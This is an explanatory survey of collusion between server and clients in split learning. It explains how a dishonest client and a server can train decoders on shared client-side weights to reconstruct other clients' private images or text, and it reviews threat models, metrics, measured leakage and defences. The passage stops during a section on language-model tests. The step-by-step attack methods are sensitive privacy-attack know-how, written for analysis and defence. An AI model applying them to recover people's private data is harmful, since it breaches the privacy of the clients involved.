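# Collusion between server and clients in split learning: how it exposes private data, and the defences

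## How split learning works and what each party sees

Split learning trains one neural network on several parties' data without gathering that data in one place. Gupta and Raskar (2018) proposed it in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* for fields such as health care and finance, where institutions often may not share their records. Each institution (a client) runs the first few layers of the network on its own machine, and a server with more computing power runs the rest. The client sends the server the output of its last layer, known as smashed data, instead of the original X-ray or bank record. However, the server and one dishonest client can together reconstruct another client's private inputs.

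Split learning also requires much less computation from each client than federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the network. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods with 100 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Each client needed about 0.15 teraflops of computation under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning. Clients do less computation because they train only a few layers, but smashed data that have passed through only a few layers are the easiest to turn back into the original data.

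### One training step

Call the client-side model $f_u$, with weights $u$, and the server-side model $g_w$, with weights $w$. The layer where the two meet is the cut layer. For a batch of inputs $x$ with labels $y$, one step runs as follows:

1. The client computes the smashed data $z = f_u(x)$ and sends $z$ and $y$ to the server.
2. The server computes the prediction $g_w(z)$ and the loss $L(g_w(z), y)$, which measures how far the prediction is from the label.
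3. The server works backwards through its own layers, updates $w$, and sends the client the gradient at the cut layer, $\partial L/\partial z$.
4. The client carries the gradient back through its own layers by the chain rule and updates $u$.

Gupta and Raskar proved that split learning gives the same result as training the whole network on one machine, because the chain rule applies in the same way wherever the network is split. After training, the client still sends $z$ for every new input it wants classified, so the exposure lasts as long as the model is in use. Attacks may be easier in this phase because $f_u$ no longer changes.

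Gupta and Raskar, the inventors of split learning, wrote that the server could build a decoder, a network that turns smashed data back into inputs, but only if the client revealed its current weights. They argued that the server could not find those weights by itself. A fully connected layer with $N$ outputs has at least $N!$ equivalent orderings of its neurons, and trying them all for a layer of 4,096 neurons, at one per second, would take longer than the age of the universe. This argument applies only to exhaustive search, but later attacks learn from examples instead. It also has little bearing on settings where other clients hold the weights too, as they do in Gupta and Raskar's own method for several clients.

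### Several clients, nearly one client-side model

In the original scheme, clients take turns training with the server. On its turn, a client asks the server which client trained last, copies that client's weights, and trains on its own data with the server. Clients can pass on the weights in two ways. In peer-to-peer mode, the server gives the new client the previous client's address, and the new client downloads the encrypted weights directly. In centralised mode, each client uploads its encrypted weights to the server or a third party, and the next client downloads and decrypts them.

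Taking turns leaves all clients but one idle. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, let them train in parallel instead. Every client sends smashed data to the main server and gets its gradient back. It then sends its updated client-side weights to a second machine, the "fed server", which averages them:

$$u \leftarrow \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, u_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of samples at client $k$ and $n$ is the total. The fed server sends the average back to every client, and the next round begins. The two versions of SplitFed differ only in how the main server updates its own layers. Using a separate fed server keeps client-side weights away from the main server only if the parties do not collude, which Thapa and colleagues assume.

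Both schemes leave the clients with nearly the same client-side model. When clients take turns, each starts from the previous client's weights and changes them only through its own training, and at the end all of them receive the last client's weights. In SplitFed, the client-side models are identical at the start of every round and diverge only until they are next averaged. Any client therefore holds a close copy of the model that produced every other client's smashed data. *Split Learning without Local Weight Sharing To Enhance Client-side Data Privacy* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that exploits this similarity and a defence that stops the weight sharing.

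*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes parallel split learning, a multi-client design in which clients train at the same time and no fed server averages their models. The models still remain identical if clients start from the same weights and average their gradients at every iteration, as in one scheme that Pham and colleagues discuss. They can diverge if the server returns a separate gradient to each client.

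In the U-shaped variant, the client keeps the last layers of the network as well as the first, so it computes the loss itself and never sends its labels. Liu and colleagues consider this essential when fine-tuning language models, whose labels are the input text shifted by one position. But the variant doubles the traffic, and the server still receives $z$.

### What each party sees

The table assumes that everyone keeps to the protocol.

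| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Server ("main server" in SplitFed) | Every client's smashed data; the labels, except in the U-shaped variant; its own layers and the cut-layer gradients | Raw inputs; readable client-side weights |
| Fed server (SplitFed only) | Each client's updated client-side weights | Raw inputs; smashed data; labels; the server-side model |
| Honest client | Its own data and client-side model; the gradients for its own smashed data; the previous client's weights or the average | Other clients' inputs and smashed data; the server-side model |
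| Outsider on the network | Encrypted traffic, or the smashed data themselves if the links are unencrypted | Anything that stays on the parties' machines |

The server often knows more about the client-side model than the table suggests. In Gupta and Raskar's protocol, it chooses the architecture and sends the first client a description of the layers, so the only part of the model it doesn't know is the weight values. A fellow client has almost exactly the weights that produced the victim's smashed data, but of the two, only the server has the smashed data.

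A party is honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") if it follows the protocol but stores and analyses what it receives. A malicious party departs from the protocol. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) makes the same distinction between passive and active attacks, and notes that passive ones are harder to detect because the attacker changes nothing in the training. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes an active attack in which the server steers the client's model towards outputs that the server already knows how to invert. Most research on defences has assumed a curious server and trustworthy clients, but Pham and colleagues also treated the clients as potentially untrustworthy.

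### Three levels of access to the victim's model

To recover $x$ from $z$, an attacker has to invert $f_u$, at least approximately. The method depends on the attacker's access to $f_u$. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) distinguishes three levels of access. It studies a trained network split between a trusted device and an untrusted cloud server, but the levels apply equally to training.

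A white-box attacker knows the structure and weights of $f_u$. It starts from a plain grey image $\hat{x}$ and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert f_u(\hat{x}) - z \rVert^2 + \lambda\, TV(\hat{x})$$

The first term favours images that would produce the observed smashed data. The second, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so it favours natural-looking images. This attack does not need data resembling the victim's.

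A query attacker (usually called "black-box") cannot see the weights but can choose inputs to $f_u$ and observe the outputs. It feeds in $m$ samples of its own, its auxiliary data, and trains a decoder $D$ on the resulting pairs to minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert D(f_u(x_i)) - x_i \rVert^2$$

$D$ is trained once and then reconstructs any input in a single pass. Anyone with white-box access can do the same by querying their own copy of the model, and with weight sharing every client has such a copy.

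A query-free attacker does not have the client-side model's weights and cannot query it, as is normal for a server acting alone. He et al. gave this attacker the later layers $g_w$ and some labelled auxiliary data. The attacker trains a stand-in $f'$ until $g_w(f'(x))$ classifies those data correctly, then runs the white-box attack on the stand-in. The weakness of this method is that a stand-in can classify well without producing the same outputs as the real client-side model.

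### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers mostly score reconstructed images with three metrics. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the original and the reconstruction, so lower means closer. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$PSNR = 10 \log_{10} \frac{MAX^2}{MSE}$$

$MAX$ is the largest value a pixel can take, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. At 20 decibels, the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full range. Because PSNR is computed from MSE, it shares the weakness of comparing pixels one at a time. Shifting a photograph of a face slightly to the left raises the error sharply, though anyone would still recognise the person. A smooth blur can score well even when nobody could recognise the person in it. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility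 for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, give this mismatch between score and recognisability as a reason for not relying on MSE alone.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images, $a$ and $b$, by brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$SSIM(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the patches' mean brightness, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ their variances, $\sigma_{ab}$ their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for an image is the average over its patches, and a score of 1 means the two images are identical. The scale runs from −1 to 1 (*MAUI*, a 2025 study of reconstruction attacks on federated transfer learning), but work on split learning usually treats it as running from 0 to 1. As a rule of thumb, He and colleagues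 counted anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

SSIM is closer to human vision than MSE, but it does not account for what a picture shows. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) had five people judge whether each reconstruction was recognisable, then ranked 14 image classifiers by how much they leaked. They compared the human ranking with each metric's ranking using Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. SSIM scored 0.29, while a good image classifier's accuracy at naming the reconstructions scored 0.70. These reconstructions came from gradients rather than smashed data, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the cause is the same in both cases, because SSIM compares images patch by patch. SSIM is reasonable for comparing attacks on the same data and model, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 does not mean that half the private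 information is now safe.

### Why inversion works, and why early cuts leak more

A network's first layers discard little information about the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the 64 filters in the first layer of He and colleagues' network turn them into roughly twenty times as many. Each of those outputs depends only on a small patch of the image, so a decoder can learn to undo the layer patch by patch. In deeper layers, each output depends on a wider area and on more nonlinear steps. In a fully connected layer, each output depends on the whole image, and there are usually far fewer outputs than inputs. He and colleagues found that reconstructions worsened sharply there. They recommended keeping at least one such layer on the client, but noted that real systems usually run all of them on the server to reduce the device's workload.

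Their results on CIFAR-10, for a network with six convolutional layers, show how depth and access work together. The figures are SSIM.

| Attacker | Cut after layer 1 | Cut after layer 4 | Cut after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Query, similar auxiliary data | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Query, random noise as auxiliary data | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| Query-free, similar data, structure known | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
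| Query-free, similar data, structure unknown | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

Almost any attacker succeeds when the model is split after one layer, but none does when it is split after six. Access matters most between those depths. At layer 4, query access raised the score from 0.17 to 0.68 for an attacker who had similar auxiliary data and already knew the model's structure. That attacker did about as well as the white-box one, so knowing the weights added little.

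Hwang and colleagues put the intuition about depth into mathematical form. Treat an image as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions and ask which directions of change in the input leave the smashed data, to first order, unaffected. If the client-side model discards the same directions for all inputs, then even an attacker who knows the model and the distribution of the data perfectly cannot do better than

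$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2}{d}\right] \ge \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left((U^\top S U)^{-1}\right)$$

The columns of $U$ span the discarded directions, and $S$ measures how tightly the data's distribution already constrains each direction. Privacy improves when the model discards more and when the discarded information is hard to guess. If the model discards no direction consistently, the bound is zero and the theorem gives the client no guarantee, although an attack could still fail.

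Depth is a weaker protection than it appears from the 2019 figures. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* that earlier attacks typically worked only on shallow models, and they designed theirs to overcome that limit. For language models, the theory favours the attacker. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models map different texts to different internal states, and recovered exact input text from those states. Given that result, each set of states has one correct input text, and the only difficulty is computing it efficiently (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026).

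A very late cut may still make recovering the input computationally hard. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of a cut at layer 30 of 32, but the device then does over 90% of the work and has little reason to use a server. Systems therefore often cut near the middle, at layer 12 or 16. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt almost completely, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. The attack required the model's weights, which at least one system for running large models across several servers routinely gives to every server.

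## What counts as collusion, and how plausible it is

The servers in Dong and colleagues' attack could reconstruct a medical prompt because they already had the model's weights. In ordinary split learning, the server holds the victim's smashed data, $z_v = f_{u_v}(x_v)$, but has no client-side model with which to invert them. A dishonest client can supply one, $f_{u_c}$, whose weights are close to the victim's. That client could not carry out the attack alone because it never receives $z_v$. An attack counts as collusion only if it fails when either party's contribution is removed, since otherwise one party could have carried it out alone.

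### Two kinds of help

Pham and colleagues describe two versions of the attack, which differ in who helps whom.

In the first, the server passes the victim's smashed data $z_v$ to the colluding client. The client runs its own data through its own model, trains a decoder on the resulting pairs and applies the decoder to $z_v$. This gives the client the victim's private data, which the server does not need to see.

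In the second, the client gives the server query access. The server chooses sample inputs, the client returns $f_{u_c}(x)$ for each, and the server trains the decoder on the resulting pairs. Here the server learns the private data and can attack every client whose smashed data it has received. The colluding client learns nothing unless the server tells it. A client could also hand over its weights, which would give the server white-box access.

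A company that wants a rival's records gains from receiving smashed data, while a server that wants query access has to give the client a reason to help. Query access may be easier to hide than sharing smashed data. The server and client can agree on a set of images in advance, and the client can submit them as an ordinary training batch. The server already knows the inputs and receives the matching outputs through the normal protocol.

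Researchers disagree on whether colluders still count as honest-but-curious. Pham and colleagues say they do, while Shabbir and colleagues list collusion among behaviours that go beyond that model. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these positions by treating colluders as semi-honest parties who follow the protocol correctly but pool what they see. The attacker's knowledge is then the union of their individual views, which in split learning contains both $z_v$ and $u_c$. Query access gives the server somewhat less, because the server sees the model's outputs but not its weights.

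### Borderline cases

| Case | Where the smashed data come from | Where the client-side model comes from | Client-server collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server enrols a client of its own | Server | The enrolled client | Yes |
| The server extracts the model from an app | Server | The app's files | No |
| A client eavesdrops on the victim | The network | The client itself | No |
| SplitFed's two servers pool what they hold | Main server | Fed server | No, the servers collude with each other |
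| Two clients pool what they hold | Nowhere | Either client | No |

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2022), in *ResSFL*, assume that the server has full knowledge of the client-side model, and call this practical because "the server can also act as a participating client". This counts as collusion, though not in the everyday sense of an agreement, because the protocol treats the enrolled client as a separate party and gives it a model that the server is not supposed to have. It is also harder to prevent than collusion with a separate client. The server needs no accomplice who might want payment or later confess, and a contract that forbids clients to help the server achieves little unless someone checks who the clients are.

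Some systems split an existing pretrained model instead of training a new one, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (2025) notes that an attacker on such a system must be able to query a "shadow" copy of the client's part. If those layers ship inside a phone app, the server's operator can install the app and run them without any participant's help. The decoder works the same way as in a collusion attack, so experiments with colluding clients also indicate what this attacker could achieve. But an extracted copy soon goes out of date during training, whereas a participant keeps receiving new versions.

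Pham and colleagues mention that a client could also get the victim's smashed data by eavesdropping, without the server's help. Encrypting the connection prevents eavesdropping but not collusion, because the server has to decrypt the smashed data to train on them.

Collusion between SplitFed's two servers would be a stronger attack than collusion between a server and a client, because the fed server has the victim's exact weights and a colluding client has only a close copy. Thapa and colleagues suggest that the main server could average encrypted weights itself, which would make the fed server unnecessary. But the clients must be able to decrypt the average to train, so any of them could pass it to the main server.

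How likely two servers are to collude depends on who runs them. *Deduplication-while-Training* (2026), a paper on federated learning, argues that a public cloud company and an independent security organisation would not collude. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) instead assumes that any third party may wish to collude with the server.

Two clients that collude without the server have no smashed data to invert. But if clients take turns training and the victim's turn falls between theirs, one knows the weights the victim received and the other knows the weights the victim passed on, so together they know its whole update. Reconstructing data from model updates is a separate attack, with its own literature in federated learning.

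### Is the threat realistic?

The case for taking collusion seriously has four premises: the server can obtain a colluding participant, that participant's model resembles the victim's, the server can store smashed data and trace them to a client, and the attackers can find suitable auxiliary data.

#### Obtaining a participant

The server needs only one client. If each of $n$ clients would independently agree to help with probability $p$, the chance of finding at least one is

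$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each client independently has a 1% chance of colluding with the server, an illustrative figure, the chance that at least one colludes is about 5% among five clients and 63% among a hundred. Real clients' decisions are not independent, but the calculation shows why large, open systems are more exposed. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) also considers it viable for a server to have some clients to collude with.

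The main reason to doubt that a server would collude with clients is that it has too much to lose. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025), a defence against malicious clients in split learning, rules out client-server collusion because a public scandal would damage the server's reputation, whereas clients may be anonymous mobile devices. The 2026 paper on homomorphic encryption and differential privacy argues similarly that large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run the servers.

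Reputation and regulation deter collusion only when someone might discover it. Sheybani and colleagues considered backdoors, which leave evidence because they change how the finished model behaves. A server that copies smashed data and trains a decoder in private doesn't change the model, so it leaves no such evidence there. Collusion is also more plausible when clients are anonymous, since a server can more easily enrol its own client if nobody checks identities.

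The objection is stronger for hospitals. Thapa and colleagues describe a setting in which hospitals admit only platforms and researchers they trust, and opt out if a platform has malicious clients or servers. A server cannot easily pass off a fake client as a hospital, so it would have to corrupt a real member or someone who works there, and a contract would give the victim grounds to sue. Vetting and contracts therefore make $p$ smaller, but they do not help the other hospitals notice a breach, and a hospital can opt out only if it knows that something is wrong.

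#### A model that resembles the victim's

Weight sharing makes this premise true by design. Pham and colleagues point out that when clients take turns, a client can attack both the client before it and the client after it. The server can also influence which client gets whose weights, and in peer-to-peer mode it could direct an accomplice to the victim.

Sheybani and colleagues' defence gives a colluding client even more material. Each client receives several recent versions of the client-side model, adds its own, removes the one that looks most likely to contain a backdoor and passes on the rest. They argue that this limits how many clients see any one update, but a colluding client would receive models from several clients' turns at once and could match each to the smashed data the server recorded at the time.

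Averaging offers less protection than it might seem to. In the attack described in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning*, the server picks the victim and a group of colluding clients for the same round, and the colluders secretly send it their models. The same idea would work on SplitFed's averages. If everyone but the victim colludes, they can recover its weights exactly:

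$$u_v = \frac{1}{n_v}\Big(n\,u - \sum_{k \ne v} n_k u_k\Big)$$

Here $u$ is the new average and the $n$ terms are the sample counts, which the colluders would need to know. In a round with two clients, the client training with the victim could do this calculation alone.

One objection is that client-side models drift apart between averaging rounds. An accomplice can reduce this problem by saving every version it receives and using the one closest in time to the smashed data. A better objection is that designers can stop sharing weights altogether, as Pham and colleagues do in P-SL. This removes the sharing that the attack relies on, but experiments must determine how much protection it gives.

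#### Storing and tracing smashed data

The server must know which client sent each batch so that it can return the gradient to that client. Li and colleagues assume that it records everything it receives, and storage is cheap enough for this. In *LightSplit*, Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) calculated that five clients training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data) would generate 152.6 gigabytes of traffic, half of it gradients returned to the clients. The smashed data for the entire training set therefore take up less than a gigabyte per epoch, and an attacker who wants each image once needs only one epoch.

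Some protocols even require the server to store smashed data. Pham and colleagues propose a version of P-SL in which the server caches clients' smashed data and labels, and mixes old samples into each new batch so that the model does not forget what it learned from earlier clients when new ones join. They see no extra privacy risk, since the clients have already agreed to send these data. But if the server colludes with a client, the cache gives them a stored set of other clients' data to attack.

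A contract could require the server to delete smashed data after each step, but clients have no simple way to check that it did. They also can't rely on secure aggregation, the usual solution in federated learning, which uses cryptography to let the server see only the sum of the clients' updates, because the main server in SplitFed processes each client's smashed data separately. The smashed data could be encrypted so that the server can compute on them without reading them, but this would require considerable computation.

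Anonymous accounts make it harder to trace a batch to a person, since the server may know only which device sent it. But the attackers need to know who sent a batch only if they are targeting a particular person. Otherwise, they can decode everything first, and a reconstructed face or medical record may then identify the person.

#### Finding auxiliary data

Shabbir and colleagues found that an attacker's data only needs a distribution similar to that of the victim's data; it does not have to be identical. A colluding client usually has such data, because it joined to train the same model on the same kind of data. The client's data matters most to a server that could not otherwise obtain similar data, such as labelled skin-lesion photographs.

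Clients' data can differ greatly, so a colluding client's data may not resemble the victim's. A children's hospital and a cancer centre may contribute scans that look little alike, and a fake client created by the server may have no real patient data. Shabbir et al. caution that attack studies often assume more capable attackers than exist in practice, including attackers with auxiliary data that closely match the training set. The results of He et al. support this caution when the network is split at a deeper layer, where random noise was a poor substitute for similar images. But when the split came after a single layer, noise worked just as well, and a white-box attacker needs no auxiliary data.

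The first of the four premises depends most on the setting. A few hospitals that know one another can reasonably doubt it, but the operator of an app with thousands of unverified users cannot. The other three follow largely from how standard split learning works. The attack is feasible if all four hold, but they can't be used to estimate how often anyone would attempt it.

### What published threat models assume

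Many papers exclude collusion, some with good reason because they study only one client. *Split Without a Leak* (Nguyen, Khan and Michalas, 2023) states that the server does not collude with the client, but its single client owns the data and would only reveal its own private data by helping the server. *Split Happens* (2025) calls it "pointless" to consider a malicious client for the same reason, and instead considers an attacker who corrupts one of two servers. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes a two-party protocol in which the server has no access to the client-side model. These assumptions are sensible for one client, but they do not carry over to a system with several.

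Thapa and colleagues consider several clients and treat all of them, along with both servers, as curious, but assume that none collude. In 2022, Pham and colleagues said they were the first to consider privacy attacks by both curious clients and a curious server in split learning. The same year, Li and colleagues gave the server the client-side model, which effectively covers a server colluding with a client, though they described only a server acting alone.

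Most threat models from 2025 and 2026 leave out collusion between the server and clients. Sheybani and colleagues let malicious clients coordinate with one another but not with the server. Cihangiroglu and colleagues consider only a curious server, which sees compressed smashed data, gradients and its own layers. Their method compresses the smashed data with a fixed random matrix that every client receives at the start, so any client could give the server both the matrix and a client-side model.

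*Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026) comes closer to addressing this kind of collusion. In its system, a client with private data hires other clients to train parts of the model. The paper normally assumes that these trainers do not collude, but adds that even if they did, they would see only smashed data with protective noise and disguised labels. These trainers do the work of a server, so the remark does not cover a second data owner who shares the victim's client-side model.

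*Guarding the Middle* (2026) assumes a server that knows the architecture of the client-side model, has data similar to the victim's and receives the smashed data. The server trains a decoder by minimising an error that includes the client-side model's outputs on the server's own samples. Besides the architecture, the server would need the model's weights or query access to compute those outputs. The threat model does not specify how the server gets this access, but a colluding client is one possible source.

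Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the server the client-side weights after every local training step, so it needs no accomplice to supply them. Their defence relies on each client disguising its smashed data with a small extra network, or adapter, that it never shares. When they tested the defence, they did not retrain the attacker's decoder on disguised data, because the server could not produce matching pairs without the adapter.

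Clients that trust one another may share an adapter. In the experiments on training quality, 64 clients formed eight groups, each sharing one adapter pair. If one member of a group gave its adapter to the server, the server could use it to train a decoder against the other members. The threat model rules this out by assuming that clients never disclose their adapters.

Some federated learning papers explicitly include collusion in their threat models. The 2026 paper on homomorphic encryption and differential privacy excludes a colluding server from its main analysis, but an appendix covers a server that may collude with all clients but one. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) goes further and allows a malicious server to collude with a stated fraction of the clients and of the parties that help with decryption. Even then, the server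 may learn the total for any element of the model update only if a minimum number of honest clients contributed to it.

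## When the server hands a client the victim's smashed data

Pham and colleagues tested a form of collusion that most of these threat models exclude, in which the server forwards the victim's smashed data to a colluding client. That client carries out the rest of the attack on its own machine while training continues normally, so the victim sees nothing unusual.

### The attack step by step

Suppose the colluding client $c$ has inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a client-side model $f_{u_c}$.

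1. The client runs each input through its model and saves the pair $(f_{u_c}(x_i), x_i)$. It has to compute these outputs for training anyway.
2. It trains a decoder $D$ on these pairs, minimising the average of $\lVert D(f_{u_c}(x_i)) - x_i \rVert^2$ as a query attacker would.
3. The server sends it the victim's smashed data, $z_v = f_{u_v}(x_v)$.
4. The client computes $\hat{x}_v = D(z_v)$, its reconstruction of the victim's input.

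The client can test the decoder $D$ before it receives anything from the server by holding back some of its own images and checking how well $D$ reconstructs them. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can try several decoder architectures. A colluding client could compare them on the held-back images and keep the best one.

The decoder never trains on a pair from the victim's model, so it has to transfer from one client's model to another's. For any input $x_v$, the triangle inequality gives

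$$\lVert D(z_v) - x_v \rVert \le \lVert D(f_{u_c}(x_v)) - x_v \rVert + K\,\lVert f_{u_v}(x_v) - f_{u_c}(x_v) \rVert$$

Here $K$ is the most that $D$ can magnify a change in its input. The first term is the error the decoder would make if the victim had used the colluding client's model. It is small when the layers are easy to invert and the two clients have similar data. The second term is the extra error from the mismatch between the two models. Weight sharing keeps that mismatch small, and it is zero when the models are identical.

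Shabbir and colleagues also argue that, because the server works with one client at a time and all clients update the same parameters, the system behaves like a single client that has everyone's data. Seen this way, the victim's images are just more inputs to a model that the decoder has already been trained to invert.

### A small example with known weights

Let each input be a pair of numbers and let the shared client-side model multiply it by a matrix:

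$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the victim's input is $(3, 5)$, its smashed data are $(2\cdot3 + 5,\; 3 + 5) = (11, 8)$. The server sees 11 and 8 but does not know $W$. A colluding client does know $W$, so it can apply the inverse:

$$W^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

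The client could also learn the inverse from examples. The input $(1, 0)$ gives $(2, 1)$ and the input $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$. The matrix $W^{-1}$ is the only one that turns both outputs back into their inputs, so two well-chosen pairs are enough to train a perfect decoder for this model.

Suppose the victim has trained a little further, and the top-left entry of its matrix has moved from 2 to 2.1. Its smashed data become $(11.3, 8)$. The colluding client still applies the old inverse and gets $(3.3, 4.7)$, which is close to the true input. For this matrix $K$ is about 2.6, so a small mismatch in the smashed data causes a fairly small error in the reconstruction. A matrix that mapped different inputs closer together would have a larger $K$, and the same mismatch would cause a larger error.

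### Nonlinear layers, pooling and learned decoders

Real client-side models also contain steps that no matrix can undo. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU follows $W$, the inputs $(3, -5)$ and $(2, -3)$ both produce $(1, 0)$. The inverse matrix turns this into $(1, -1)$, which matches neither input. A decoder trained on squared error instead predicts the average of the training inputs that produce $(1, 0)$, which is $(2.5, -4)$ if the two inputs are equally common. The same averaging makes reconstructed images blurry.

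Pooling discards information more directly, by merging neighbouring values into one. Max pooling keeps only the larger of 11 and 8, so the server receives 11, but the input $(5, 1)$ also gives 11. If the second number in the colluding client's own records is always two more than the first, then $(3, 5)$ is the only input that fits, and a decoder trained on those records can learn to produce it. Auxiliary data therefore matter more as the client-side model discards more information.

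The first layers of an image classifier usually discard less information than these examples suggest, because when one filter loses a detail, another often keeps it.

A client that knows the weights can also use methods other than a learned decoder. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, lists an attack that inverts the client-side model one layer at a time. The attack needs no real auxiliary samples, but it needs the model and its batch-normalisation statistics, the stored averages that the network uses to rescale its values. A colluding client has both for its own copy of the model. The client can also start the white-box attack from $\hat{x}_v$ instead of a grey image, and adjust $\hat{x}_v$ until the model's output matches $z_v$.

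### The measured leakage

Pham and colleagues ran the attack with six clients, each holding a balanced share of the data and a client-side model with two convolutional layers. Client 1, the attacker, trained a decoder on its own images and applied it to the other five clients' smashed data. The figures below are SSIM scores.

| System | Client 2 | Clients 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Split learning, clients taking turns | 0.96 | 0.95 |
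| SplitFed, with averaged weights | 0.97 | 0.97 |

All of these scores are far above He and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 for a recognisable image. SplitFed's slightly higher and more even scores are consistent with weight sharing causing the leak, since averaging gives every client the same model at the start of each round. Stronger evidence requires attacking clients that do not share weights, which the same study also did.

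Pham and colleagues experimented with Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and with CIFAR-10, but the table of results does not show which dataset produced these scores. Fashion-MNIST is more likely, because the comparison of defences in the same part of the paper uses it. This matters when interpreting the scores because Fashion-MNIST pictures, which are 28 pixels on each side and show a single item on a plain background, are easier to reconstruct than CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

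### Why the training order matters

When clients take turns, some of them hold closer copies of the victim's model than others. In the experiment the clients trained in a fixed order, from client 1 to client 6, and then started again. Client 2 begins with exactly the weights that client 1 passed on, so its first batch of smashed data comes from a model that client 1 knows perfectly. The two models then move apart. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, after $t$ updates they differ by

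$$u_2^{(t)} - u_1 = -\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} g_s$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient of client 2's weights at step $s$. By the time client 3 starts, the model has moved by client 2's entire turn.

Client 1 also has a close copy of the model used by client 6, the client before it in the cycle. Client 6 passes its final weights to client 1 at the start of the next round, and those weights are only one update newer than those that produced client 6's last batch. Client 4 is the hardest to match because every batch it sends comes from a model at least two full turns away from any version client 1 holds.

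Pham and colleagues say that neighbouring clients are the most exposed, but their scores support this only weakly. Client 2 scored 0.01 higher than the others, which could reflect which images it had, and client 6 scored no higher than client 4. A likely reason is that two convolutional layers change too little during a few clients' turns to confuse the decoder. The clients' order should matter more early in training, when weights change quickly, and when each client trains for a long time before passing the weights on.

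The server can reduce the mismatch further by choosing which smashed data to forward. In SplitFed, every client computes its first batch of each round with the same averaged model, so the colluding client has the exact weights for all of those batches. Suppose a victim has 100 batches of data and shuffles them before every round. Each image then has a 1% chance of landing in the first batch, and after 100 rounds about 63% of the images would have appeared there at least once:

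$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Averaging weights more often would not help the victim, because it would create more of these batches. When clients take turns, only the next client's first batch matches this exactly. After training, though, all clients receive the same final weights, so their order no longer matters.

### How far the image results carry

Nobody appears to have repeated this version of the attack with larger images or deeper client-side models. Larger images alone may not offer much protection, because a decoder can undo early convolutional layers patch by patch. Depth probably matters more. *Exploring the Privacy-Energy Consumption Tradeoff for Split Federated Learning* (2023) found that reconstructions had lower SSIM when clients ran more complex models, and attributed this to the additional nonlinear steps. More complex models also use more of the client's energy, so the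 study recommends weighing energy against privacy when choosing the cut layer. A client-side model with only two convolutional layers uses relatively little energy but also gives relatively little privacy.

The balanced data also favoured the attacker. Pham and colleagues did not measure leakage between clients whose data differ. Such differences would make the decoder's training images less suitable, and each client's training would move the shared weights further from the colluding client's copy. The colluding client could partly compensate by adding public images to its own, since it can run any image through its model.

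### Tests on language models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Federated Splitting Framework for LLMs*, tested a colluding client on LLaMA2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Here the client helps the server instead, by giving it the client's own private text. The server already receives that client's smashed data, so it can match the text to the smashed data. It trains a decoder on these pairs and applies it to the smashed data of a second, honest client.

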